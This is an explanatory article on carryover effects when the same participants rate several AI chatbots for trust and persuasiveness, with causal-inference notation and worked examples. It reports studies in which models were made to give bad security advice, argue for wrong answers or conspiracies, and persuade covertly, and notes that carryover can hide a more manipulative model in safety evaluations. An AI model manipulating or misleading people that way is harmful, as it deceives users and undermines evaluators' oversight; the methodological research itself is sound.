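# Exposure carryover in studies where the same people judge several AI systems for persuasiveness and trust

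## What is exposure carryover in studies of AI systems?

Exposure carryover is the effect that using one AI system has on how a person later responds to another. It becomes a problem when researchers ask the same people to judge two or more systems, because a rating of the second system may depend partly on what the first one was like.

In a simple example, a research team wants to know which of two chatbots, model A or model B, people trust more. It recruits 200 people. Each person chats with one model for ten minutes, rates their trust in it from 1 to 7, and then does the same with the other model. The team randomly assigns 100 people to start with A and 100 to start with B, then compares the models' average ratings.

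Using A first can change how a person rates B. If A is quick and links to its sources, someone who had no firm idea of what a chatbot should do may come to expect the same from B, and rate B lower for answering without sources than they would have if they had never used A. If A makes an embarrassing mistake, the person may decide that chatbots in general are unreliable and rate B lower for that reason. Because both a good and a bad first model can lower the second rating, the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In a persuasion study where both chats cover the same topic, someone who has already heard the case for a policy from A may also have little room left to shift their opinion when B presents it.

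Some evidence supports these concerns. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) reviews economics experiments and reports that people who have something to compare with generally, though not always, behave more rationally and follow social norms more closely. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Those whose chatbot argued for the conspiracy reported greater trust in AI afterwards. Because this was trust in AI generally, it could easily carry over to the next chatbot a person uses, though this is an inference.

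### The basic terms

The plan with 200 people is a within-subject design, which means each participant receives every condition, one after another. A condition is whatever the researchers vary, which here is the model. In a between-subject design, each participant receives only one condition, so 100 people would get A and the other 100 would get B. A period is one slot in which a participant receives a condition and the researchers measure the outcome. A sequence is the order in which a participant receives the conditions. The plan has two periods and two sequences, A then B and B then A. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial.

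A carryover effect is a change in a later outcome caused by an earlier condition. List calls the absence of such effects "causal transience" and considers it typically the hardest assumption to meet in a within-subject design.

The team wants to estimate the standalone effect, which is the average difference between A and B among people who have used neither model earlier in the study. They can estimate it directly from the first period, because nobody has used the other model yet. Liu and Zhang (2026) make this point about survey experiments in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, where they explain that the first period of a within-subject study remains a valid between-subject study. Using data from the second period requires further justification.

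Researchers usually guard against carryover with counterbalancing and washouts. Counterbalancing means assigning participants at random to different orders so that each condition appears equally often in each period. A washout is a gap between periods meant to let the first condition's effect fade. In a drug trial, researchers can base the gap on how fast the body clears the drug, but conversations have no equivalent rate. Even in medicine, a washout may not remove all carryover, as *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) warns. For example, people who take Ozempic in the first period may start exercising more and continue after the drug has worn off (Ho and Min, 2025, *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*). Similarly, someone who learned from model A to ask for sources may still ask for them a week later when using model B.

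### Fatigue, practice and guessing what the researcher wants

Answers can also change over a session regardless of which model came first, which is called a period effect. Ho and Min give the example of people who solve problems once in silence and once with background music. They may do better the second time because they know the format by then, or worse because they are tired.

Suppose people who have seen no other model in the study rate model A 5.0 on average and model B 4.5, so the standalone effect is 0.5. Suppose also that boredom lowers each person's second rating by 0.3.

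- People who start with A rate A at 5.0 and B at 4.2, a difference of 0.8.
- People who start with B rate B at 4.5 and A at 4.7, a difference of 0.2.

With counterbalancing, the average of the two differences is 0.5, which is correct. But if there is also a carryover effect, so that meeting A first lowers B's rating by another 0.4 while meeting B first doesn't change A's, the average will be wrong. The first group's difference grows to 1.2, the second group's stays at 0.2, and the average rises to 0.7. This happens even though the order was perfectly balanced, because counterbalancing cancels carryover only when its average size is the same in both sequences.

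Even fatigue counts as carryover when it depends on which model came first. If model A writes very long replies and model B writes short ones, people who start with A will be more tired when they begin the second chat than people who start with B.

Demand effects, in which participants answer as they think the researcher wants, are a separate problem. They can occur in a study with a single chatbot, since participants can guess that the researchers hope for high ratings. A second chatbot makes the study's purpose easier to guess. When participants answer the same questionnaire again and only the model has changed, they can see what is being compared, and some may report a difference because they think the researchers want one. One remedy is to hide the purpose. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, studied trust but told participants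 that they were evaluating the usefulness of a new cybersecurity chatbot.

Concealment is harder when people arrive with strong views about AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how access to AI changes human performance. The paper lists expectancy effects among the problems that standard remedies don't adequately address in studies of language models.

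### What the studies measure

Persuasion studies often ask people to rate their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project, did this with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked with a model instructed to push one side of a question or read flip cards that leaned the same way. The team counted how many people crossed the midpoint towards the model's side and how many grew firmer in a view they already held. Each person received only one condition, so this is a between-subject study even though everyone gave two ratings. Researchers call measuring before and after a single treatment a pre-post design.

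Rating something on a scale doesn't commit participants to anything, so many teams also measure actions. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they would sign a petition and whether they would give part of a bonus (three dollars in the US) to a non-profit that, unknown to them, did not exist. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured real donations to Save the Children and found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

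Trust questionnaires range from a single question to a long list of them. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust a chatbot's responses, then rated this again after learning whether its answer had been correct. Participants in *Authorship Drift* (2026) rated their trust after every turn of a writing task.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gave 60 people a questionnaire about AI in general before the study and a near-identical one about a particular chatbot afterwards. The average score rose from 3.57 to 3.85, which the paper treats as trust gained through interaction. Part of that rise could come from the change in wording, since people may regard one pleasant chatbot more favourably than AI in general.

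All of these questionnaires measure trust, a stated willingness to depend on a system. Reliance means following the system's output in practice. Lit and colleagues show that the two can differ widely. Their 15 participants set up security on a Windows machine with a chatbot's help while the researchers logged what they did. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a model trained to give bad advice, such as running several antivirus programs at once. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. The sample is small, but the paper's title describes a person who relies on a chatbot without believing it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, each participant had two chat partners, one human and one AI. The researchers used questionnaires to measure trust in each partner and separately measured whether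 participants would install an app when that partner asked.

Trust ratings and behaviour need separate treatment because carryover could affect one without affecting the other. A participant might rate system B a 4 only because they gave system A a 5, but still follow B's advice because they have no better source. Another might get into the habit of accepting A's suggestions and go on to accept B's, while reporting less trust. Finding no carryover in ratings therefore does not rule it out in behaviour.

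### Four ways of meeting more than one system

Repeated exposure is common in this field. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, an average of nearly three per person. Repeated exposure happens in four ways.

The plan with 200 people tests concurrent models in random order, meaning that both models are available at once and chance decides which comes first. The same design can include many more than two systems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), each of 115 participants held 18 chats across nine variants of one chatbot and rated each variant on a 7-point scale. In the half of the study that varied warmth and competence, trust was about 2.3 points higher for the most competent variants than for the least competent. The main statistical model accounted for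 the participant and the variant being rated, but not for the variant that came before. Someone who has just struggled with a deliberately incompetent chatbot may well rate the next one more generously. The 2.3-point gap was measured among people who had seen the whole range, and it could be smaller among people who meet only one variant.

A developer who tests each release on the same group as it comes out can't shuffle the order, because the newer version doesn't exist yet when the older one is tested. Everyone judges the older version first, so any real difference between the versions is mixed with the effects of practice, fatigue and carryover. Lit and colleagues chose a fixed order on purpose, with three tasks of good advice before two of bad, to build trust first. Their result applies to bad advice from a chatbot that has already been helpful, and people might treat the same advice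 from an unfamiliar chatbot quite differently.

Exposure can carry over from one study to another when both recruit the same people. Many teams find participants through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. The study in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), on chatbots that correct their own errors, was open only to people who had completed at least 100 earlier Prolific studies. Such rules help screen out careless respondents, but they also favour people who may have chatted with another laboratory's model the month before. Each study then appears to have a between-subject design, because any earlier exposure is recorded only in another team's data.

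*Use of similar systems outside the study.* *Authorship Drift* accepted only people who had used a language model within the past month, in order to study established habits. Paskov and colleagues describe how everyday AI use makes it hard to find or keep a control group that doesn't use AI. Random assignment spreads this outside experience evenly across groups on average, so it need not bias a between-subject comparison. But it does limit what "standalone" can mean, because few participants will be new to chatbots, even if they are new to both models in the study.

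### Why researchers use the design, and what depends on the answer

Researchers use within-subject designs because they can often reach the same precision with fewer participants. Some people give everything a 6 and others give everything a 3, and comparing each person's two ratings removes that difference. Ho and Min add that some groups, such as venture capitalists, may be too small to recruit enough people otherwise. The design is also popular in political science, where Liu and Zhang cite a count of 83 articles that justified repeated measurement by citing a single 2021 paper. Of those articles, 33 used a within-subject design.

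Studies of AI influence inform judgements about risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years on dozens of these studies, with more than 80,000 participants, according to its report *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Developers use such studies when they decide whether to release a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the misuse risks the company tracks, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

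Google considered a comparison between two models as part of its decision to deploy Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 Prolific participants, in which the new model changed beliefs and behaviour more than flashcards did on most measures but showed no statistically significant difference from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the new model had not reached its threshold for manipulation and, with similar findings for other risks, judged it acceptable to deploy. The company does not state whether any participant talked with both models, which would have to be the case for carryover between them to affect the comparison. If many did, and the earlier conversation had already produced most of the possible change in their beliefs and behaviour, a more manipulative new model could have looked no worse than the old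 one.

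## What must be true for the comparison to be valid?

Counterbalancing cancels carryover only when the carryover is equally large, on average, in both orders. Writing down every response a participant could have given, including those the study never records, helps show why.

Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for the ratings a person would give under each possible sequence of models. In the plan with 200 people, Y₁(A) is the rating a person would give model A in the first period, and Y₂(A, B) is the rating they would give model B in the second period after using A in the first. Each person has six potential outcomes and reveals two of them.

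| Potential outcome | What it describes | Who reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁(A) | Rating of A, used first | People who get A then B |
| Y₁(B) | Rating of B, used first | People who get B then A |
| Y₂(A, B) | Rating of B after A | People who get A then B |
| Y₂(B, A) | Rating of A after B | People who get B then A |
| Y₂(A, A) | Rating of A after A | Nobody |
| Y₂(B, B) | Rating of B after B | Nobody |

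The last two outcomes never appear because nobody uses the same model twice. Ho and Min point to another missing pair, the ratings that people would give A or B in the second period if they had joined the study only then. We can write these as Y₂(none, A) and Y₂(none, B). Measuring the standalone effect in the second period would require these newcomers' ratings.

The notation already makes three assumptions. The first is that each person's ratings depend only on the models they use, which could fail if participants compare notes online. The second is that model A is the same for everyone, which could fail if its developer updates it during the study. The third is that the model a person will use second has no effect on their first rating. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* calls this "no anticipation" and considers it plausible when people don't know what they will get next. Participants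 who know from a consent form that they will rate two chatbots may still hold back their highest ratings in case the second is better. If both groups read the same form, the first period is still a fair comparison, but among people who expect another chatbot.

### What each period estimates

Liu and Zhang build the average ratings from a few quantities. Let m₁ be newcomers' average rating of A in the first period and m₂ their average rating of A in the second; the difference is the period effect. Let τ be the standalone effect, here B minus A. Let C(A→B) be the average change in B's rating caused by using A first, and C(B→A) the average change in A's rating caused by using B first. People are randomly assigned which model to use first, so the two groups are alike on average and the same quantities apply to both.

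| Order | Average in period 1 | Average in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | m₁ | m₂ + τ + C(A→B) |
| B then A | m₁ + τ | m₂ + C(B→A) |
| B minus A | τ | τ + C(A→B) − C(B→A) |

In the first period, subtracting A's average from B's leaves τ. In the second, m₂ cancels but the two carryover terms remain. Their difference is the carryover gap, δ, so the second period gives τ + δ. The pooled estimate averages the two contrasts, giving τ + δ/2.

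Pooling therefore works when δ is zero, and δ can be zero even if carryover is large. If any first chat makes people ten points more sceptical, both second-period averages fall by ten and the difference between them stays the same. Carryover can also raise some people's ratings and lower others', as long as its average is the same in both orders. In the earlier example with bored participants, half of the 0.4-point gap was added to the pooled estimate, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7.

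Liu and Zhang also analyse a survey experiment in which 453 people said how far they supported government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", answering both versions in random order. On a three-point scale, the word "welfare" lowered support by 0.289 in the first period and 0.268 in the second, for a pooled estimate of 0.278. The two periods differ by only 0.021, so pooling hardly matters here, though a study of this size could miss a larger difference.

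Pooling must also give the two orders equal weight, even if more people follow one than the other. Shi and Ye (2023) warn in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* that the period effect biases a simple average over all participants when the groups differ in size. With boredom but no carryover, people who started with A showed a difference of 0.8 and people who started with B showed 0.2. If two-thirds of participants start with A, averaging over people gives 0.6, although the true effect is 0.5.

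### Two examples with opposite errors

In the first example, which uses invented numbers, newcomers rate A at 60 out of 100 for trust and B at 66. People who have just used A find B more impressive than newcomers do and rate it at 70, while people who have just used B find A less impressive and rate it at 56.

| Order | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | A: 60 | B: 70 |
| B then A | B: 66 | A: 56 |
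| B minus A | 6 | 14 |

Carryover raises B's rating by 4 points and lowers A's by 4, so δ is 8. The pooled estimate is 10, two-thirds larger than the standalone effect of 6.

Carryover can also bias persuasion comparisons in the other direction. Suppose that two models argue for the same side of a question, and that the weak model moves newcomers 5 points towards that side while the strong model moves them 9. Half of the shift from the first chat remains when the researchers measure attitudes after the second. People who start with the weak model end up 2.5 + 9 = 11.5 points from where they began, and people who start with the strong model end up 4.5 + 5 = 9.5 points away.

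| Order | Shift after period 1 | Shift after period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak then strong | 5 | 11.5 |
| Strong then weak | 9 | 9.5 |
| Strong minus weak | 4 | 2 |

The strong model has a larger carryover effect than the weak model, which raises the ratings of the weak model when it is judged second. The difference in carryover, weak minus strong, is 2.5 − 4.5 = −2, so the pooled estimate is 3 when the standalone effect is 4.

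Comparing the results from the two orders would not have exposed the larger error. In the trust example, people rate B ten points higher than A whichever system they see first, and this result is wrong in both orders. In the persuasion example, the strong model appears to be ahead by 6.5 points in one order and behind by 0.5 in the other, yet the pooled estimate is off by only 1 point. The difference between the orders' results reflects the period effect and the sum of the two carryovers, whereas the bias in the pooled estimate comes from the difference between the two carryovers.

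If a fraction r of the first shift persists and the second shift adds to it, the second-period contrast is (1 − r)τ and the pooled estimate is (1 − r/2)τ, where τ is the true difference between the models. With r between 0 and 1, the pooled estimate understates that difference by at most half. Persistence of this kind cannot reverse the difference or create one between two equally persuasive models.

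Trust ratings have no such limit. If people's second ratings moved 4 points towards the first model instead of away from it, B would score 62 after A and A would score 64 after B. The second period would then favour A, although newcomers prefer B. Carryover can also create a gap between models that newcomers rate equally. For example, newcomers might give 60 to both a careful but curt model and a friendly but careless one. If using the careless model first made people suspicious and lowered the careful model's rating to 52, while the opposite order had no effect on ratings, the pooled estimate would favour the careless model by 4 points.

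The persuasion example measures each shift from people's attitudes before either chat. Researchers could instead measure attitudes again just before the second chat and count only the change from there. This would remove the bias if the shift left over from the first chat stayed constant during the second. It would not help if the first chat had made people harder to persuade, because the second shift would then be smaller. Shi and Ye raise a related concern about crossover trials that adjust for a new baseline in each period, because the first treatment may already have affected the second baseline.

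The assumption of equal carryover is most plausible when two models are nearly the same, because they will probably leave similar impressions. It is harder to defend when one is much more capable or much friendlier than the other, but studies are often designed to measure those differences.

### Ho and Min's three conditions

Ho and Min ask when second-period ratings can stand in for newcomers' ratings. They call their answer sequential exchangeability, and it has three parts.

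One condition is controlled carryover, which means that the earlier model makes no further difference once researchers have accounted for what a person is like at the start of the second period. Y₂(A, B) must then equal Y₂(none, B), and the same must hold for every other combination. The trust example fails this condition if people simply judge B against their memory of A, since B gets 70 from people who have used A and 66 from newcomers.

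For a counterbalanced study, Ho and Min accept a weaker condition called "simple" carryover, in which C(A→B) and C(B→A) are equal on average, whatever their size. Equal carryovers cancel, which is why δ is zero in Liu and Zhang's derivation. The stricter condition applies to sequential studies in general, including those in which some people stay with the same treatment, where the carryovers need not cancel.

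Ho and Min use a hypothetical opioid painkiller, which works well but causes painful withdrawal, to show how badly "simple" carryover can fail. The placebo has no lasting effect, so people who take it first respond to the drug as newcomers would. People who take the drug first are in withdrawal when they get the placebo, and they report severe pain. In Ho and Min's story, the regulator concludes that the drug increases pain. A comparison of drug and placebo ratings would err the other way, because withdrawal raises the pain reported on the placebo and makes the drug look even more effective than it is.

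The second condition is ignorability in period two. Among people with the same measured characteristics, the model that someone gets second must be unrelated to how they would have rated the models as a newcomer. Random assignment ensures this in the first period, but in the second, everyone who gets model B has just used model A. Suppose using A teaches people to check answers against a source and using B does not. The people who rate B in the second period will have learned to check, and if checking makes them harsher judges, they will rate B lower than newcomers would.

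Dropout can cause the same problem. If A is so slow that a fifth of its users quit before the second chat, those who go on to rate B will be unusually patient. Ho and Min describe a cancer trial in which the sickest patients in the control group die before the second period, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

The remaining condition, parallel trends, requires newcomers' ratings of both models to change by the same amount between the periods. Suppose the two chats are a week apart and, in between, newspapers report that A's developer leaked its users' conversations. Newcomers in the second week would trust A less and B about as much as before. The difference between the models' trust ratings would grow, but not because of anyone's first chat.

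The conditions can be hard to tell apart. Ho and Min's example of non-parallel trends is a problem-solving prompt that changes how people approach later problems. This happens only if people receive the prompt in the first session, so it could equally be an example of carryover.

Liu and Zhang's δ covers all of these problems, because their appendix defines it as any difference between the second-period effect and the first. It is zero if Ho and Min's conditions hold without any adjustment for participants' characteristics, but it can also be zero when one failure happens to offset another. The three conditions are therefore more useful for planning a study, since they give researchers specific things to look for, while δ measures the combined effect of any failures.

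### Direct and indirect carryover

Ho and Min distinguish direct from indirect carryover. In direct carryover, the first treatment itself affects the second outcome. In indirect carryover, the first treatment changes something about the person, and that change affects the second outcome. In their Ozempic example, any drug still in the body would cause direct carryover, while a new exercise habit would cause indirect carryover.

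Shi and Ye describe how habits might carry over in a trial called the REACH study. In it, 247 adolescent girls and young women used two forms of HIV prevention for six months each, a vaginal ring that they replaced monthly and a pill that they took daily. The researchers could not ethically include a washout, a gap between the two that would have left participants without protection. Shi and Ye worry that participants who had got used to the ring, which takes almost no effort, might find daily pills especially burdensome. They call this behavioural carryover and note that washouts do little to remove it.

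Carryover between chatbots is probably closer to the ring than to a drug. A chatbot leaves nothing in the body, so any carryover must work through memories, expectations, skills or habits. Whether that counts as direct or indirect carryover depends largely on which of these the researchers treat as measurable characteristics.

Researchers can adjust for carryover that works through a characteristic they have measured. Ho and Min simulated a study of 1,000 people in which the first treatment affected the second outcome only by changing one characteristic. Adjusting for that characteristic recovered the true effect, while adjusting only for the period did not. In a chatbot study, researchers would have to know which expectations matter and measure them before the second chat. Even then, asking people whether they expect a chatbot to cite sources might lead them to expect it.

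Ho and Min warn against conditioning on first-period outcomes, such as the first trust rating. Suppose A is the better model and we compare only people whose first rating was 5. Those who gave a 5 to B, the worse model, are probably more generous raters than those who gave a 5 to A. In the second period, the more generous raters rate A and the stricter ones rate B, so the adjustment would make A look better than it is.

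### Why a random order is not enough

Ho and Min use "sequential exchangeability" differently from its usual meaning, which comes from epidemiology and goes back to James Robins's 1986 paper *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. The paper deals with people exposed to a hazard at work over many years. Workers who become disabled tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. Those with the longest exposure are therefore often the ones who stayed healthy, so the hazard can look safer than it is.

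*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Robins and Miguel Hernán, gives the standard definition. Among people with the same history of treatments and measured characteristics, a person's next treatment must be independent of their potential outcomes. In one of the book's examples, an HIV study assigns treatment at random every month. Untreated patients have an 80% chance of treatment if their count of CD4 immune cells is low and a 40% chance if it is high, while previously treated patients have a 50% chance. Sicker patients get treated more often, but the study still meets the condition because only chance and the recorded history determine who gets treated.

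This definition places no limit on carryover. A treatment given in January can affect a patient's health in June without violating the condition. The condition concerns how people come to receive a treatment, whereas Ho and Min's version also restricts how earlier treatments affect later outcomes.

A counterbalanced study of two chatbots meets the older condition. Chance decides which model comes first, and that determines which comes second, so the participant's traits influence neither. But *Causal Inference* also requires positivity, meaning that every treatment of interest must have some chance of occurring after each relevant history. No participant can get the same model twice, so the study can estimate the averages of Y₂(A, B) and Y₂(B, A), but not those of Y₂(A, A) or Y₂(B, B). The study also has no newcomers in the second period, and randomising the order does not make people who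 have just used one chatbot comparable to people who have used neither, because it only makes the two groups alike before they start.

When everyone has already used A, the effect of B compared with A is specific to people with that history. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* defines a separate effect for every possible history. With two models and two periods, there are three effects: one for newcomers, one for people who have used A, and one for people who have used B. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' study each held 18 chats, and even with only two models, 18 periods would produce 262,143 separate effects.

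The second-period comparison in a counterbalanced study doesn't estimate any of these effects. One group used A and then B, and the other used B and then A, so the groups differ in both their current model and their previous one. Ho and Min point out that this comparison can still be sensible if the order itself is of interest. For example, a school might want to know whether to teach New Math before or after a standard curriculum. A team that wants to know which chatbot newcomers trust more has a different question.

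Some of the difficulty arises because, in a counterbalanced study with two models, the first model a person uses determines the second. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2021) show in *Panel experiments and dynamic causal effects* that commonly used estimators are biased when earlier treatments carry over and a person's successive assignments are correlated. Counterbalancing two models is an extreme case of such correlation. If a separate coin toss decided the second model, about half of the people who got B second would have used A first and half would have used B, and the same would be true of the people who got A second. Carryover would still exist, but both groups would have the same mix of histories.

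Bojinov and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people repeatedly played a game where they could cooperate or betray each other, with payoffs that varied at random. They found suggestive evidence that the payoffs in earlier games affected how much people cooperated in later ones, perhaps because players were still learning how the game worked. Chatbot users may learn similarly, though the experiment doesn't test that.

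Carryover is sometimes part of the effect a study needs to measure. *Treatment Effect Learning Under Sequential Randomization* (Friedberg, Mudd and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses the older definition to analyse online experiments in which people return for several sessions. The aim is to estimate the total effect of receiving a treatment in both sessions compared with receiving it in neither, which includes carryover. In one of the paper's simulations, a standard method had a mean squared error about six times that of a method that modelled the sequence. A company that wants to know how months of use affect its customers may prefer this total to the standalone effect. A counterbalanced study with one turn per model would not provide it, because nobody uses the same model twice.

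### Carryover or an effect that changes over time?

In the trust example, B's lead over A grew from 6 points to 14. Carryover could explain this, but so could press coverage that criticised A and praised B in the week between the chats. In that case, people with no earlier chat would also have given A 56 and B 70 in the second week.

Both explanations predict the same four averages, 60 and 66 in the first period and 70 and 56 in the second. They differ only in their predictions for outcomes the study doesn't observe. If the press caused the change, people who used A twice would rate it 56 the second time, and people who used B twice would rate it 70. If contrast between the models caused the change, people who used the same model twice would presumably stay near 60 or 66. Telling the explanations apart would require extra groups who use the same model in both periods.

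*Principled analysis of crossover designs* proves that if researchers assume only that future treatments don't affect earlier outcomes, the difference between the groups in the first period is the only unbiased estimate of the first-period effect that they can form from the study's averages. Under that assumption, no weighting of those averages gives an unbiased estimate of the carryover effect, or of the second-period effect given a history, and a larger sample doesn't change this.

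Liu and Zhang's derivation has five unknowns (m₁, m₂, τ and the two carryover effects), but the study produces only four averages. If both second-period averages fall by 3 points, the cause could be fatigue or an equal amount of carryover in each order. Researchers can estimate the difference between the two carryover effects, but only by assuming that τ stays the same from one period to the next. Fatigue could break that assumption. If tired participants give ratings closer to the middle of the scale whichever model they used first, the second-period difference will shrink, much as it does when persuasion persists.

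The meaning of the pooled estimate also depends on whether the press or carryover caused the change. Shi and Ye show that, without carryover, pooling gives the average of the effects in the two periods, even if they differ. If the press caused the change, the pooled estimate of 10 points is a fair summary of newcomers' 6-point lead for B in the first week and 14-point lead in the second. If carryover caused it, newcomers preferred B by 6 points in both weeks, and the other 4 points of the estimate come from people having used the two models one after the other.

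## How does one persuasive conversation affect the next?

A person who talks to a second persuasive chatbot may arrive with a changed opinion, a memory of the first chatbot's arguments and some suspicion of chatbots in general. How much these matter depends partly on whether both conversations cover the same issue. If model A argues for a higher minimum wage and model B then does the same, B is trying to change an opinion that A has already changed. If B argues about immigration instead, the changed opinion on wages no longer matters, but someone who has decided that the chatbots are trying to persuade them may still resist.

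Persuading people on one issue doesn't seem to change their attitudes on unrelated issues. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, gave each of five groups a newspaper op-ed on a different policy, such as Amtrak or a flat tax, and asked everyone about all five policies. Each op-ed changed its readers' opinions on its own subject, but their opinions on the other subjects were indistinguishable from a control group's. People's openness to the next argument could still change even when their opinions don't.

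### Two conversations on the same issue

The simplest kind of carryover is leftover attitude change. In the earlier example, half of the first shift remained, so the pooled estimate of the gap between the two models was 3 points instead of 4. Measuring attitudes again just before the second chat recovers the models' true shifts of 5 and 9 points, as long as the leftover shift stays constant.

The correction can overshoot if the shift from the first chat is still fading. Suppose researchers take the new measurement immediately after the first chat, and half of the shift fades during the second. The strong model then appears to move people from 5 to 11.5, and the weak model from 9 to 9.5. The second-period gap becomes 6 and the pooled estimate becomes 5, so the correction turns an understatement into an overstatement. Shifts in opinion probably don't fade that fast, but part of an immediate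 shift may be politeness towards the researchers, which could fade that quickly.

A new measurement also can't undo changes in how people respond to persuasion. The next table assumes that half of the first shift remains and stays constant during the second chat, and that researchers measure each second shift from a new baseline. The true gap is 4 points throughout.

| What else the first chat does | Strong model's shift when second | Weak model's shift when second | Gap in period 2 | Pooled estimate |
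|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Leaves less distance to cover, and each model covers a fixed share of it | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Brings people closer to a hard limit, 10 points from where they began | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Makes people half as responsive, if the strong model came first | 9.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Makes people half as responsive, if the weak model came first | 4.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 | 1.75 |

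In the two middle cases, the first conversation leaves less room on the scale for the second. In the fixed-share case, people start 20 points from full agreement, and the weak model covers 25% of whatever distance is left while the strong one covers 45%. Both models therefore look weaker in second place than they are. The strong model loses more for each point already covered, but the weak model covers fewer points before it, so the two effects cancel and each model loses 1.1 points. A study would measure the difference between the models correctly but underestimate each model's effect against a control. With a hard limit, only the strong model runs out of room, so the measured gap between the models shrinks.

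How much room people have left to move does appear to matter in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, but 3.7 points among people at the 75th. That pattern would fit equally well if persuasion closed a fixed share of the remaining room or if agreement had a hard limit. People who agreed from the start may also differ from people whom a chatbot has just persuaded.

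The same experiments suggest that a second model could be much less persuasive if people have already heard its arguments. Across 13 conditions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact. AI made about 37 such claims per conversation when the researchers let it write freely and about 12 when they held it to human speed and length. Suppose a weak model's 12 claims all appear among a strong model's 37. People who start with the strong model will hear nothing new from the weak one, so the weak one will seem to have almost no persuasive effect.

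Even so, the comparison can be accurate. If the effects don't fade and only new claims change opinions, everyone hears the same 37 claims in either order and ends up 9 points from where they began. The strong model adds 4 points after the weak one, and the weak model adds none after the strong one, so the gap is still 4. Forgetting would complicate this, because some of the second model's measured effect could then come from reminding people of what the first one told them.

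Someone who has moved a slider from 40 to 55 and typed out their reasons may stay at 55 whatever the second chatbot adds, because they want to be consistent. If both models argue for the same side, this reduces the shift measured for whichever model comes second. Counterbalancing the order deals with the problem if both models leave people equally committed to their new position. If the stronger model leaves people more committed, the weaker model's shift is reduced more when it comes second, and the pooled estimate exaggerates the stronger model's lead.

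No AI trial appears to have isolated this effect. In some of the follow-up surveys, Coppock randomly varied whether the answer options ran down or across the page, to check whether people were repeating answers they remembered. The layout made a negligible difference. This is mildly reassuring for surveys ten days apart, but people remember an answer from ten minutes ago much better.

### Suspicion and later resistance

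One conversation can affect another on a different issue, most obviously by making people suspicious. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret it. The theory seems to apply to chatbots, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive.

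Participants often notice that a bot is trying to persuade them without being told. In a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, some people had a single chat with a bot that openly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They agreed far more strongly than people who had chatted about something apolitical that the bot was trying to persuade them, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Most studies of AI persuasion use open argument of this kind, so many participants would begin a second chat expecting another attempt to persuade them.

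The best evidence on how one persuasive conversation affects the next comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, and each participant had the same kind throughout. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

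People gave the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans, a lead of 7.6 points. But Claude started about 13 points ahead and lost about 1 point with each further question, while the human persuaders' success rate held steady. On that trend, Claude's lead had shrunk to about 4 points by the last question. A study that asked each person only one question would have reported a lead nearly twice the average over ten.

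Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for right answers, compliance fell by 0.45 points, which could have been chance. Liu and colleagues also found that compliance was 60.5% after a participant had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

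This looks like people learning to discount an unreliable chatbot, though the analysis was exploratory and people were not randomly assigned to resist the chatbot. People who resist one wrong answer are probably harder to persuade in general, and they gave many of the answers in the "after" group. Claude's messages may also have become less effective as the quiz went on. The share of words reused from earlier messages was barely higher for Claude than for the human persuaders, but an automated count found many more repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits in Claude's messages.

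Each participant dealt with only one persuader, so the quiz doesn't show whether doubts about Claude would carry over to a different model. If they did, a misleading model would lower the results of whichever model came next. If the whole 12-point drop carried over to an honest model, and the honest model didn't affect the misleading one when the order was reversed, the pooled estimate would be off by 6 points in the misleading model's favour. That is almost as large as Claude's average lead over humans.

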